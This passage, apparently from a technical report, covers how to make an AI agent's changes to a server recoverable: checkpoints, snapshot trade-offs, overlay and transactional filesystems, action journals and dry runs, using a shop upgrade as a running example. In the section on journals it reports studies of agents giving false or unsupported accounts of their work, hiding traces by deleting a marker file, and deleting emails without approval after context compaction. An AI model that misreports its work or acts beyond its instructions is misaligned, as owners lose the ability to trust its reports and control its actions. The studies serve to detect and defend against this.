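The developers tested DeltaBox on recorded SWE-bench runs in which an agent tried several approaches and backtracked, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores per run. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds on average and restoring took 1.86. With E2B, saving took 1,072 milliseconds and restoring took 425. Copying the files and then repeating the agent's earlier commands took over 14 seconds per restore. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the total running time with E2B but only 1–2% with DeltaBox.

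Fast checkpoints take extra memory because each frozen copy keeps old memory contents that the original has since changed. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can keep memory use flat by discarding checkpoints the agent can no longer return to and not making new ones after commands that only read files, though it must then rerun those commands when it restores. On disk, it stores only the 4 KB blocks that an edit changes, if the underlying filesystem supports this.

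These times do not predict how long it would take to save the shop's server. DeltaBox saves the agent's process and the folder with the task's code, but not the kernel or files elsewhere in the sandbox. Its fastest method works only for a process with a single thread, and a database server has many.

Crab works with ordinary containers and uses standard tools, ZFS to save files and CRIU to save memory. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel record which files and processes each turn of the agent has changed. Crab then saves the files, the processes, both or neither, and holds back the model's next reply until the save is complete. Wu and colleagues found that between 70% and 87% of turns, depending on the agent, needed no save. Crab missed none of the changes in the 2,063 turns they labelled by hand.

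File snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds even under heavy use, but memory saves took 47 seconds when 64 sandboxes each saved 1 GB at once. Crab avoids most memory saves, so half of its saves finished within 0.1 seconds and 99% within a second. With 96 sandboxes on one machine and one crash per task, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted runs. Saving everything after every turn made some tasks take 3.78 times as long.

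The size of a process checkpoint depends mainly on how much memory the programs use. Wu and colleagues cite a baseline of about 185 MB for an agent's own software, with bursts above 4 GB when the agent runs tools. A hundred complete checkpoints at the baseline would take up about 18.5 GB, though saving only what changed since the previous checkpoint would reduce that.

### When a snapshot is worth taking

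Let *p* be the probability that an action causes damage that the snapshot could repair. The snapshot is worth taking if

*p* × (loss without it − loss with it) > cost of taking it.

Suppose the upgrade has a 0.001 chance of ruining the server. Rebuilding the server by hand would take eight hours, restoring a snapshot would take five minutes, and making the snapshot takes two seconds. The expected saving is 0.001 × (28,800 − 300) = 28.5 seconds, about 14 times as long as the snapshot takes to make. Nobody knows the true probability for a particular agent and command, but the owner only needs to know whether it is more than about 1 in 14,000, because above that the snapshot saves time on average. A major upgrade is surely riskier than that.

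The "loss without it" depends on what other copies exist. If the server made a snapshot ten minutes ago, a new one saves only the ten minutes of work since then. The expected saving falls to 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 seconds, which is less than the two seconds the snapshot takes. A checkpoint that takes 11 milliseconds would still be worthwhile.

A snapshot saves nothing when a mistake's effect is outside the machine, such as an email sent wrongly to every past customer, because the loss is the same with or without the snapshot. In other cases the formula can understate the benefit. An owner whose business could not survive eight hours of closure should pay more than the average saving to avoid it. The "loss with it" should also include any work done after the snapshot that restoring would erase.

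### Choosing the trigger

An agent should take a snapshot before installing packages, because installation can change many system files at once and the agent knows beforehand that it is about to happen. The shop's agent should stop the database, take snapshots of the system and the data, and check that both exist before installing anything. If either snapshot fails, the agent should not install the packages. In Hermes, a failed checkpoint does not block the agent's next action, which may be reasonable for small edits to code in Git but not for an upgrade. Staging the changes before they take effect can reduce the risk further.

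Taking a snapshot before every privileged command is simple to enforce but often wasteful, because some of those commands only read logs. If each snapshot took two seconds, 200 commands would add nearly seven minutes. One snapshot before a group of related commands gives most of the protection, because the owner would rarely want to return to the middle of an installation.

Wu and colleagues' data suggest that a harness would miss many dangerous commands if it picked them out by name, as Hermes does. Shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls in their Terminal-Bench runs, and only 5.3% of those commands contained a redirect into a file. A command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or deletes a folder. DeltaBox's optional filter is safer because it lists the commands that only read and makes a full checkpoint for everything else. Crab doesn't depend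 on the command's name because it checks what changed.

Taking snapshots on a timer limits the damage from changes that no rule flagged as risky. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets users of its testing software save a checkpoint at a fixed interval, such as every three turns. To choose an interval in hours, suppose damaging mistakes happen at a rate λ, each snapshot takes *C* hours of working time, and the server makes one every *T* hours. A mistake destroys *T*/2 hours of work on average, so the average time lost per hour is *C*/*T* + λ*T*/2. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/λ).

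With one damaging mistake per 1,000 hours and a two-second snapshot, the best interval between snapshots is about 63 minutes. If the shop can lose at most fifteen minutes of orders, the server should take a snapshot at least every fifteen minutes. The calculation assumes that someone notices the damage at once. If nobody does, the newest snapshots will contain the damage too, and the owner will need an older one.

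### Keeping snapshots and testing them

A snapshot has to last until someone notices the mistake. Claude Code keeps the file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and deletes them after seven days without use. Those limits may suit a coding session, but a fault in the shop's monthly accounts could take longer to appear. The owner should keep the snapshot from before the upgrade until orders, refunds and the next month's accounts have all worked. Hourly snapshots can expire after a few days.

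Deleting old snapshots may free less space than expected. If two ZFS snapshots both hold the same 10 GB of deleted logs, removing one frees none of that space, and the system then counts the whole 10 GB against the other. Oracle's *Disk Space Accounting for ZFS Snapshots* describes this effect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tells users of its evaluation platform to expect storage to grow with the number of test runs, the number of snapshots per run and the size of each snapshot, and to delete old checkpoints themselves.

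A full-disk snapshot also saves any credentials stored on the disk, as Crabbox, a tool for running commands on rented cloud machines, warns its users. One type of Crabbox checkpoint cannot be deleted early and expires only 30 days after its creation or last restore, so Crabbox advises users to replace any password or key the checkpoint may have captured.

The five-minute repair time in the calculation is a guess until someone tests a restore. If restores work only half the time, and a failed one leaves the owner with the full eight-hour rebuild, the expected saving falls from 28.5 seconds to about 14. ZFS makes a trial fairly easy because it can create a clone, a writable copy of a snapshot that initially takes no extra space. The owner can start a second copy of the shop from the clone, with its network access blocked so it cannot charge cards or send email, and check that MariaDB opens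 and a test order goes through. Debian's *zfsconcepts* says the original snapshot cannot be deleted while the clone exists, so the owner should remove the clone afterwards. A clone uses the same disk as the live shop, so the owner should also restore the backup on a different machine and time it.

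## Can an agent's changes be held back until they are checked?

A snapshot lets the owner go back after an agent has changed the live machine. Alternatively, the agent can work on a separate copy, whose changes reach the live machine only after a person or a program has checked them. Databases have worked roughly this way for decades, using transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. Files are harder to handle this way because many unrelated programs use them at once, and most of those programs have no way to mark where a group of changes begins and ends.

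### The four properties of a transaction

Linux keeps user accounts in three files that have to agree: `/etc/passwd`, `/etc/shadow` and `/etc/group`. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) describes what happens if the machine crashes while `useradd` is creating an account, after it has written `/etc/passwd` but before it has written `/etc/shadow`. The new user cannot log in, and running the command again fails because the account seems to exist already, so an administrator has to repair the files by hand.

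A transaction would prevent this through four properties, known as ACID. Atomicity means either all three files change or none does. Consistency means the result obeys stated rules, such as every account in the first file having an entry in the second. Isolation means other programs never see a half-finished change, and transactions running at the same time give the same result as if they had run one after another. Durability means that once a transaction has committed, or taken effect, its changes survive a crash.

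An ordinary filesystem offers atomicity only for single operations. A program can write a new version of a file under a temporary name and rename it over the old one, so that other programs find either the old version or the new one. There is no equivalent for a group of files, such as the thousands that an upgrade replaces. An extra layer can hold back an agent's changes as a group, which provides isolation and some atomicity, and writing them to disk provides durability. Consistency is the hardest to provide. A filesystem can keep its own index in order, but whether an online shop's checkout still works depends on rules that someone else has to write and check.

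### Working on an overlay

An overlay filesystem presents two folders to the agent as one. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes OverlayFS, the version built into Linux, which combines a lower folder of originals with an upper folder that starts out empty. Suppose the lower folder holds the shop's website. When the agent reads the checkout page, it gets the original. When it opens the page for editing, OverlayFS first copies the whole file into the upper folder, and the agent edits the copy. If the agent deletes the product photographs, OverlayFS keeps the originals and hides them from the agent by adding markers called whiteouts to the upper folder. The web server still reads the lower folder, so customers see the old page and all the photographs.

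When the agent finishes, the upper folder contains only its changes. The owner can inspect them, and would probably notice that the photographs were gone. The owner can discard the changes by deleting the upper folder. OverlayFS has no command for applying them, so another program has to copy the edited files into the live folder and delete whatever the whiteouts hide.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found OverlayFS awkward for agents. Renaming a large original file copies its entire contents, and a single upper folder shows the combined changes but not which command made each one. Adding a new layer after every command would separate the changes, but in tests OverlayFS slowed as layers accumulated and failed at about 50.

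They built a replacement called YoloFS, which stores the contents of changed files separately from the list of paths that lead to them, so a rename alters only the list. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes to the live files. YoloFS covers the whole filesystem, which matters because 42% of the harm in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed reached beyond the agent's project folder.

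On a workload that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary filesystem and needed an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. The changes are easy to discard as a group, but YoloFS commits them one path at a time, so a customer who loads the checkout during the commit might get the new page with old supporting code.

An overlay also holds back only changes to files. An agent working inside one can still send an email or read a password, and discarding the overlay does not undo either action. YoloFS can therefore stop a command that tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user whether to allow it.

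### Replacing the whole system in one step

Some versions of Linux build an updated system beside the running one and switch to it at the next start. openSUSE's transactional-update tool makes a snapshot of the system's files, installs the updates in it and marks it as the system to start next. The machine keeps running from the original files throughout. According to openSUSE's *High Level Concept*, the marking is atomic, so the machine starts the old system if the power fails before that step and the new one if it fails afterwards. If any update fails to install, the tool applies none of them.

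OSTree, a tool for managing several versions of an operating system, gives each version its own folder and starts the machine from exactly one of them. OSTree's *Deployments* explains that the versions share unchanged files, so keeping two need not take twice the space. NixOS, a version of Linux, builds the system from a written description and never overwrites the previous build. The boot menu lists earlier builds, called generations, until someone deletes them. *Purely Functional System Configuration Management* calls these upgrades only "mostly atomic", presumably because NixOS can also switch a running machine to a new build, restarting its services one after another.

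These systems would protect the shop from a half-installed upgrade, whereas an overlay that commits changes gradually might not. But Debian's standard upgrade replaces files in place, so the owner would first have to move the shop to a different kind of system, which would probably be a bigger job than the upgrade.

An agent used to ordinary Linux could lose its own work on a system that uses transactional updates. SUSE's *Administration using transactional updates* warns that running the update tool twice without a restart creates two separate snapshots, both based on the system that is still running. If the agent installs a web server with one command and a payment module with the next, the machine will restart with the payment module but not the web server. The `--continue` option adds the second change to the first, but the agent has to know to use it.

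### The data that an update leaves out

All three systems leave out `/var`, which holds the shop's database. Rolling back `/var` would usually delete new orders (Forster 2017, *Transactional Updates with Btrfs and RPM*). The update cannot safely change `/var` in advance either, because the running system still depends on it. openSUSE gives the example of a package that converts a database to a new format while the old database program is still using it. An update also cannot reach `/opt` or `/srv`, where many servers keep their web pages, according to openSUSE's *Packaging for transactional-updates*.

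The riskiest part of the shop's upgrade would therefore happen outside the transaction. MariaDB 11.8 would convert the live order database after the restart, and version 10.11 might then be unable to read it. NixOS has the same problem with PostgreSQL, another database. According to NixOS, new versions will probably be unable to read existing data, so it has a setting that keeps the older version until the administrator chooses to upgrade. The shop could similarly run 10.11 on the new system for a few weeks, if a suitable build exists, and then take a separate snapshot before converting the data.

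### Why operating systems don't already offer transactions

TxOS, the experimental version of Linux that Porter and colleagues built in 2009, came close to what the shop needs. A program marked the start and end of a transaction with two calls to the kernel, `sys_xbegin()` and `sys_xend()`. During the transaction, the program worked on private copies of everything it used, and at the end the kernel put all the changed copies in place at once. Undoing a failed installation removed only that installation's changes, whereas restoring a disk snapshot also removes any unrelated work done since the snapshot. Installing the SSH software in a transaction took only about 10% longer than usual.

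TxOS had large gaps, though. It supported 150 of Linux's 303 system calls (the requests programs make to the kernel) and none for networking, so for an upgrade, the agent would at least have to download all the packages before starting the transaction. Each transaction had to fit in memory. A program that sent a message to another program and waited for the answer could wait forever, because the kernel might hold the message back until the transaction ended. Converting the kernel took about 8,600 lines of new code and roughly 14,000 lines of minor changes, which would be a heavy burden to maintain. OSCAR Lab, which hosts the code, still describes it as a proof of concept for Linux 2.6.22.6.

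Microsoft introduced Transactional NTFS with Windows Vista, letting a program group changes to several files, the Windows settings registry and a database into one transaction. Microsoft's *Alternatives to using Transactional NTFS* now advises against using it, citing "extremely limited developer interest", which the company attributes mainly to the feature's complexity. Microsoft instead suggests writing a new file and swapping it for the old one when changing a single document, using an installer to change many files, and using a database for structured data. Microsoft's *Transactional NTFS* warns that future versions of Windows may not include the feature.

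This history is only partly discouraging for agents. Application developers had to learn Transactional NTFS and rewrite their programs to use it, while a harness can run an agent's commands inside an overlay without help from the people who wrote them. A contributor to *Transactional NTFS future*, a forum discussion, had watched the feature for more than ten years and seen real use only in registry transactions and installers. Much of an agent's work in maintaining a server is installing software, so low demand elsewhere may not matter much. The few people who build the harness still have to handle the complexity.

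### Yan's test of a transactional sandbox

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applied the idea to each of an agent's commands. A policy first sorts the command into one of three groups. Read-only commands such as `ls` run immediately. Commands on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /` or `mkfs`, which formats a disk, never run. For anything else, such as installing a Python package, the sandbox copies the project folder, runs the command and looks at its exit code, a number that programs return when they finish. Zero normally means success. If *S* is the state before the command and Δ the change it makes, then

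new state = *S* + Δ if the exit code is zero, and *S* otherwise.

The tests used a 250 MB Python project and ten scenarios, five with valid commands and five with syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. Yan reports that in 20 attempts per category, the sandbox ran every read-only command, blocked every destructive one, rolled back every failure and kept every valid change. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds in the sandbox and 4.69 seconds without it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but those times imply 39%. Yan also tried Google's Gemini CLI, but it stopped at a sign-in prompt, so there is no result to compare.

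Eighty successes in eighty attempts are weak evidence of reliability on a real server. A sandbox that failed 14% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 20 independent attempts, and attempts drawn from ten scenarios are not very independent. The agent ran on a tiny model, with about 26 million parameters, so its mistakes may not resemble those of the models people use for administration. The perfect blocking result shows only that the policy recognised commands on its own list. Zhong and colleagues found 52 public reports of similar filters misjudging a command because they checked its text and not its effect.

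The rollback rule is the more serious weakness. When `rm` deletes a folder of photographs, it returns zero, the code for success, so Yan's sandbox would keep the deletion and discard the copy. The sandbox would catch an installation that stops halfway, which is a common and annoying fault, but almost none of the losses between July 2025 and November 2026 came from commands that reported failure.

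The sandbox also changes the live project while the command runs, so it doesn't hold the changes back. Its copying wouldn't scale either, because at the same speed, copying 100 GB would take about 12 minutes for each command. However, Yan's test machine used ZFS, whose copy-on-write snapshots would remove most of that delay.

### Who decides that a change is good?

Yan's exit code is the crudest of several possible judges. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use a model's confidence instead. Their system, ACID-Agent, redefines the four properties for agents, so that consistency, for example, means that a result fits the task and the evidence. It breaks a job into short cycles of exploring data, running code and validating the result, and passes on only what survives validation. To measure confidence in a piece of code, it takes the probability *p* that a small language model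 assigns to each of the code's *n* tokens, or fragments of text, and calculates

confidence = exp((log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

It does this with and without the notes from exploring the data. If the notes make little difference, the code probably doesn't use the evidence, and the agent retries up to twice. Execution errors and a language model's review can also trigger a retry.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% with Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. Discarding failed attempts seems to help, since the score on the benchmark's environmental tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the agent's files and memory.

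None of this involved repairing a machine, and the confidence check looks unsuited to that task. An agent that has mistaken photographs for old logs will have recorded them as old logs in its notes, so deleting them will appear well supported.

The agent itself may judge better if it can see what its commands did. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. When YoloFS listed the changed files after each command, Claude noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks.

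In the remaining three, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One installation script replaced two configuration files with its own defaults, and Claude judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The shop's upgrade could easily overwrite the web server's settings in the same way. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot.

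Zhong and colleagues count all 11 tasks as safe, because the user could still reject the changes before committing them. But a program played the user, so the tests don't show whether a person would have noticed. A single review at the end is less tiring than approving every command. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. However, nobody will read all of the thousands of files that a system upgrade changes.

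A better check for the shop is to place a test order on the staged copy, using the same isolated test that checks a restored snapshot. Someone should write that test before the upgrade begins, preferably not the agent, because it might test only what it remembered to change.

*Cordon* (2026) proposes a broader check at the end of a task. It holds back the agent's external effects as well as its file changes, then examines them together, along with where each result came from and whether the agent had the authority to act on it. This would work for confirmation emails, which can wait in a queue, but not for a card payment if the agent needs the bank's answer before it can continue, the same difficulty TxOS had with replies.

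### When someone else edits the same files

Suppose the agent starts editing a staged copy of the price list at 10:00, a member of staff corrects a price in the live file at 11:00, and the owner commits the agent's version at noon. If the commit replaces the live file with the agent's copy, the correction is lost. YoloFS gives agents working at the same time separate views of the files, but leaves other systems to reconcile their changes. OverlayFS is stricter. Brown says nobody may change the lower folder while the overlay is in use, and that the overlay's behaviour is undefined if they do. Because a live database constantly changes its files, the lower folder should be a read-only snapshot of them.

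A three-way merge can save many of these edits. It compares the original file with both newer versions and keeps each side's changes where they don't overlap. OSTree does this for the settings in `/etc`, using the old defaults, the machine's current settings and the new defaults. It normally merges when it builds the new system, so it loses any later changes made before the restart. A "staged" update delays the merge until shutdown, which avoids the loss but makes restarting slower. In openSUSE, if the update and the administrator both change the same file between the build and the restart, the administrator's change is lost, and the system records the conflict in its log after the restart.

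Merging also cannot detect every conflict. If the agent removes a function from one file while a colleague adds a call to it in another, neither file has competing edits, but the shop's website will break.

Longer transactions make conflicts more likely. Suppose the agent touches *a* new files per hour out of *N*, while other people and programs change *m* files per hour at random. After *t* hours, each outside change has a probability of *at*/*N* of conflicting with the agent's work by hitting a file it has touched. Over a job of *T* hours, the expected number of conflicts is *maT*²/(2*N*). With 10,000 files, 100 touched by the agent each hour and 20 changed by others, a one-hour job has about a 10% chance of at least one conflict, and a three-hour job has a 59% chance. The expected number grows with the square of the time because a longer job both touches more files and leaves more time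 for others to change them. Real edits cluster in a few busy files, so the true risk is probably higher.

When two programs' changes conflict, one program has to wait or start again. TxOS could make an ordinary program wait, and between two transactions of equal priority it favoured the older one. An agent's three-hour job would usually be the older, so the staff's work would be delayed. *User-level operating system transactions* (Spinellis, 2009) describes a system that lets everyone keep working and checks for conflicts only when a transaction is ready to commit. That suits the staff better, but the agent may find out after three hours that it has to redo the job.

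Dividing the upgrade into shorter transactions reduces the conflicts, but the owner loses the guarantee that either the whole upgrade happens or none of it does. If the fourth of six steps fails, the first three have already taken effect. Even a short transaction on a copy of the files is impractical for the order database, because every sale is a conflicting change. The shop has to either stop taking orders while the agent converts the data or record the new orders separately and add them afterwards.

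## What do action journals and dry runs add?

Suppose the agent makes forty changes to the shop's server during the upgrade, and the next morning the owner notices that customers have stopped receiving confirmation emails. Restoring the snapshot from before the upgrade would probably bring the emails back, but it would also remove the new kernel, the security fixes and every other change that worked. The owner still wouldn't know which change had broken the email, so if the agent repeated the upgrade, it might well repeat the fault.

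An action journal is a lasting record of what the agent intended, what it did and how to reverse it. The owner can use it to find changes to the mail system, for example, and undo only those. A dry run is a command mode that reports what would change without changing it, which can catch some mistakes before there is anything to undo.

### Recording the intention first

In write-ahead logging, as *LogAct* (2026) describes it, a database writes a description of each transaction to a log before it modifies the data. If the database changed the data first and the power failed, it could restart with a half-finished change and no record of having begun it.

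A harness can do the same for an agent by recording the intention, running the command and then recording the outcome. After a crash, a command with no entry never started, and a command with a recorded outcome has finished. If only the intention was recorded, someone has to inspect the machine before doing anything else. For example, the server might lose power while the agent is moving the product photographs to a second disk. On Linux, `mv` moves a folder between disks by copying it and then deleting the original, so the new folder may hold half the photographs and the old one all of them. Repeating the command would make things worse, because the new folder now exists and `mv` would put a second `photos` folder inside it.

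In an example from *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, a payment company charges a card but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores a record authorizing each action before starting it, and starts each action only once. That should prevent a second charge, but somebody still has to check with the payment company whether the first one went through.

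A database can reverse its changes because it has a fixed set of operations. *LogAct* points out that an agent's actions can be anything, with no predefined way to undo them. The agent's journal therefore needs an inverse command for each change, and that command is only a guess until someone tests it.

### A journal for the shop's server

Here are three of the forty entries. The harness writes the first six rows before the command runs and the last two afterwards. Nginx is the shop's web server and Postfix is its mail program.

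| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02 | 10:04 | 10:15 |
| Purpose | Free space on the system disk | Serve the photographs from their new folder | Send email through the provider's newer port |
| Command | `mv /srv/shop/photos /data/photos` | `sed -i 's#/srv/shop/photos#/data/photos#' /etc/nginx/conf.d/shop.conf`, then `systemctl reload nginx` | `postconf -e 'relayhost = [mail.example.com]:587'`, then `postfix reload` |
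| State before | 4,210 photographs in the old folder; new folder absent | Saved copy of `shop.conf` | Port 25 |
| Files touched | Both folders | `shop.conf` | `/etc/postfix/main.cf` |
| Inverse | `mv /data/photos /srv/shop/photos` | Reverse the edit to `shop.conf`, then reload | `postconf -e 'relayhost = [mail.example.com]:25'`, then `postfix reload` |
| Check | Count the photographs | Open a product page | `postfix check` |
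| Result | 4,210 | Photographs appear | No errors |

The fault is in entry 3. The email provider accepts mail on port 587 only after a login, which the agent never set up. `postfix check` missed this because it mainly examines the ownership and permissions of Postfix's files and doesn't send mail. The owner can search the journal for mail settings, run the inverse command from entry 3, send a test email and keep the other 39 changes.

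Some changes need more fields in their journal entries. Waghmare and Sufi note that the existing flags on agents' tools don't directly specify which action would reverse a change, who has the authority to restore the old state, or how long that remains possible. Undoing entry 2, for instance, depends on a saved copy that a cleanup job might delete after a month, so the entry should include the copy's expiry date.

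Each entry should cover one reversible change. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) observes that actions bundled into a program are easier to log but often harder to roll back safely. If the agent had made all three changes in one script, the journal would contain only one command, and the owner would have to work through the script to fix the email.

### Undoing one change among many

Suppose the second disk starts to fail and the owner wants the photographs back where they were. The inverse from entry 1 runs without an error, but every product page loses its pictures because nginx still reads them from `/data/photos`. Entry 2 depends on entry 1, so the owner has to reverse entry 2 as well. Before running an inverse, a harness could search later entries for the same folder and warn if it finds any. The search would miss a program that uses the folder without naming it in any command.

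Undoing changes in reverse order avoids this problem. *POLAR* describes a system called STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions so that it can do this. But to reach entry 1 that way, the owner would have to undo all 39 later changes, which is hardly better than restoring the snapshot. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective method, which builds a graph of the steps that depended on a faulty memory. It leaves alone any steps that have independent support and repeats only the affected ones that matter to the answer. However, this method repairs the agent's own records, and a similar graph for a server would need to include every program that reads a changed file.

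An inverse may also be applied to a file that someone has edited since. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 edits to Python files in several formats. When the file had shifted by a single line, edits that gave line numbers damaged 99.1% of the files without an error. A diff, which includes some unchanged lines around each change, never landed in the wrong place because the program refused it if those lines didn't match. Diffs succeeded in only 38–54% of the altered files, depending on how strictly the program matched them. For the shop, a refused repair that someone finishes by hand is better than a corrupted web server configuration.

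A program should produce the diff by comparing the old and new files. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) found diffs written by models unsafe for unattended configuration changes, even when the intended change was known and correct. Checking the diff and asking the model to try again didn't solve the problem, because the new diff could fail in the same way.

Sometimes the journal doesn't show which action caused a problem. *SetupX* (2026), which covers agents that set up software projects, describes early fixes that seem to work but create a conflict several steps later, when the other attempts made since then make the responsible step hard to find. If a single change is to blame and the owner can return to any point in the sequence, they can test the midpoint to learn which half contains the change, then repeat with that half. Finding one change among forty this way takes at most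 six tests.

### The model's account and the harness's log

The model has to record the purpose of each change in the journal, since that purpose usually appears nowhere else on the server. The harness should record the command and its result, because models' accounts of their own work are often incomplete and sometimes false.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. Any short summary leaves things out, and a model that had to log every step would surely include more. False claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Reports also tended to resemble the original plan more closely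 when the agent had departed further from it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). Many of these claims appeared alongside real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy", but the health result came from an older version. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if it correctly recorded that `postfix check` found no errors and then told the owner that email works. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares reports with the preceding records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct, but it needs a reliable log.

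Even an agent that discloses a problem may misreport it. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran planted code that loaded in place of a genuine software module. Of the thirteen final reports that mentioned the security issue, three denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed 2, 6 and 19 executions. In one trial the agent had also deleted the file that marked the execution, so inspecting the folder afterwards would not have shown whether the code had run. Delegation is another source of error, because Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, as Anthropic acknowledges in a statement quoted in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

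Harnesses can record much of this automatically. For each tool call, the AgentRewind system from Zhuang and colleagues stores the arguments, the result, any error and references to the versions of the workspace saved before and after the call. *LogLook* (2026), a planning system for robots, logs every command it executes, including measurements of the robot's gripper, while the model keeps separate notes on its target and plan. The model still has to judge whether a command achieved its purpose.

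Harness logs have gaps too. If the agent runs a cleanup script, the harness may record only the command that started the script and the script's output. Linux's audit system can record each file deletion, which would help after a loss like the one the developer alleged in September, but its log can become very large.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how much extra detail in a journal can help trace faults. They planted faults in 120 multi-step runs, such as a rollback that restored only some of the agent's state. A log of tool calls alone identified the step responsible in 16.7% of the runs. Adding records of what moved between the conversation, the agent's memory and the machine raised this to 98.3%. The records were designed to expose the kinds of faults that were planted, so real faults would probably be harder to trace. The records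 averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

They recommend storing the records where the agent cannot change them. Each record contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. The shop's agent has root access and could erase a journal on the server, so the harness should send each entry to another machine. The journal would also survive a mistake that destroyed the server's disk.

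### When the harness compresses the conversation

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, many harnesses replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of coding sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. An upgrade with hundreds of commands could easily trigger compaction.

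Compacting an agent's context into a summary may drop a safety instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails without approval afterwards in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13. In wider tests, compaction kept 17% of such instructions on average, while extracting them separately and attaching them to the summary kept over 90%. A journal should therefore include the owner's standing instructions, and the harness should show them to the model again after each compaction.

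Summaries can also add errors. In a case from *Slipstream* (2026), a summary turned a narrow fix into an instruction to remove calls to a function everywhere, and the agent made changes nobody had requested. A convincing summary may also keep the agent from checking the original. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that when the harness discarded old tool output, agents reread files about four or five more times per task than with the full conversation. With a summary instead, they took only 1.26 extra steps of any kind.

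On the shop's server, a summary might include the fact that the agent moved the photographs and updated nginx but omit the exact folders and the number of files, so the agent should read the original journal entries before reversing anything. *L3M* makes this possible by keeping the full log and using it to build what the model sees. Compaction then shortens the model's view and leaves the log intact.

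### Passwords in the journal

A journal of exact commands will probably contain a password eventually. An agent might type the database password in a command, or open a configuration file that holds the key to the shop's payment account. If the harness stores every tool's full output, it copies that key too. The PocketOS agent found the token it misused by searching the program code, and another agent could find passwords and keys by searching a journal that includes them.

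Removing a secret from a log is difficult. Ding and colleagues point out that trimming an append-only log, which accepts additions but no edits, breaks the record of where information came from. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers and hashes in the main log and the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The owner could then delete a sensitive command's text without breaking the chain of hashes. A simpler approach is to keep the secret out of the log by having the command read it from a protected file and recording only the file's name. Saved copies of old configuration files need the same protection as the originals. If a password gets into the log anyway, the owner should change it.

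### Previewing real commands

Several common administration tools can preview a change or check a new configuration.

| Command | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `apt full-upgrade --simulate` | Packages to install, upgrade and remove | Whether the installation scripts will work and the new kernel will fit on the boot partition |
| `terraform plan` | Cloud resources to create, change and destroy | Some errors that appear only when the cloud company carries out the request |
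| `rsync -a --delete --dry-run --itemize-changes /srv/shop/ /backup/shop/` | Files to copy and delete | Whether the files in the source folder are the right ones |
| `nginx -t` or `sshd -t` | Whether the program can read its configuration | Whether the settings do what the owner wants |

Before the upgrade, the simulation might show that `apt` would remove `mariadb-server`. That would be a good reason to stop, and the removal is easy to miss once hundreds of packages are installing.

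Terraform creates and changes cloud resources to match a written description. A change that looks small, such as moving a database to another region, can require deleting the resource and creating a new one. Terraform's plan, which lists changes before they are made, marks these replacements, so an agent should ask the owner before applying a plan that deletes a database or storage volume.

The `rsync` command above copies the shop's pages to a backup folder, and its `--delete` option removes files from the backup that no longer exist in the original. If the agent has just emptied the original folder by mistake, the command will delete every file in the backup, which may be the last good copy. A dry run lists those deletions before they happen.

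The harness can require a preview. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent called OPENDEV, whose harness can run a check before each tool call. The check can block the call or rewrite it, for example by adding `--dry-run`. The harness should notify the model when it adds this flag, or the model may proceed as if the change had been made.

### What a preview misses

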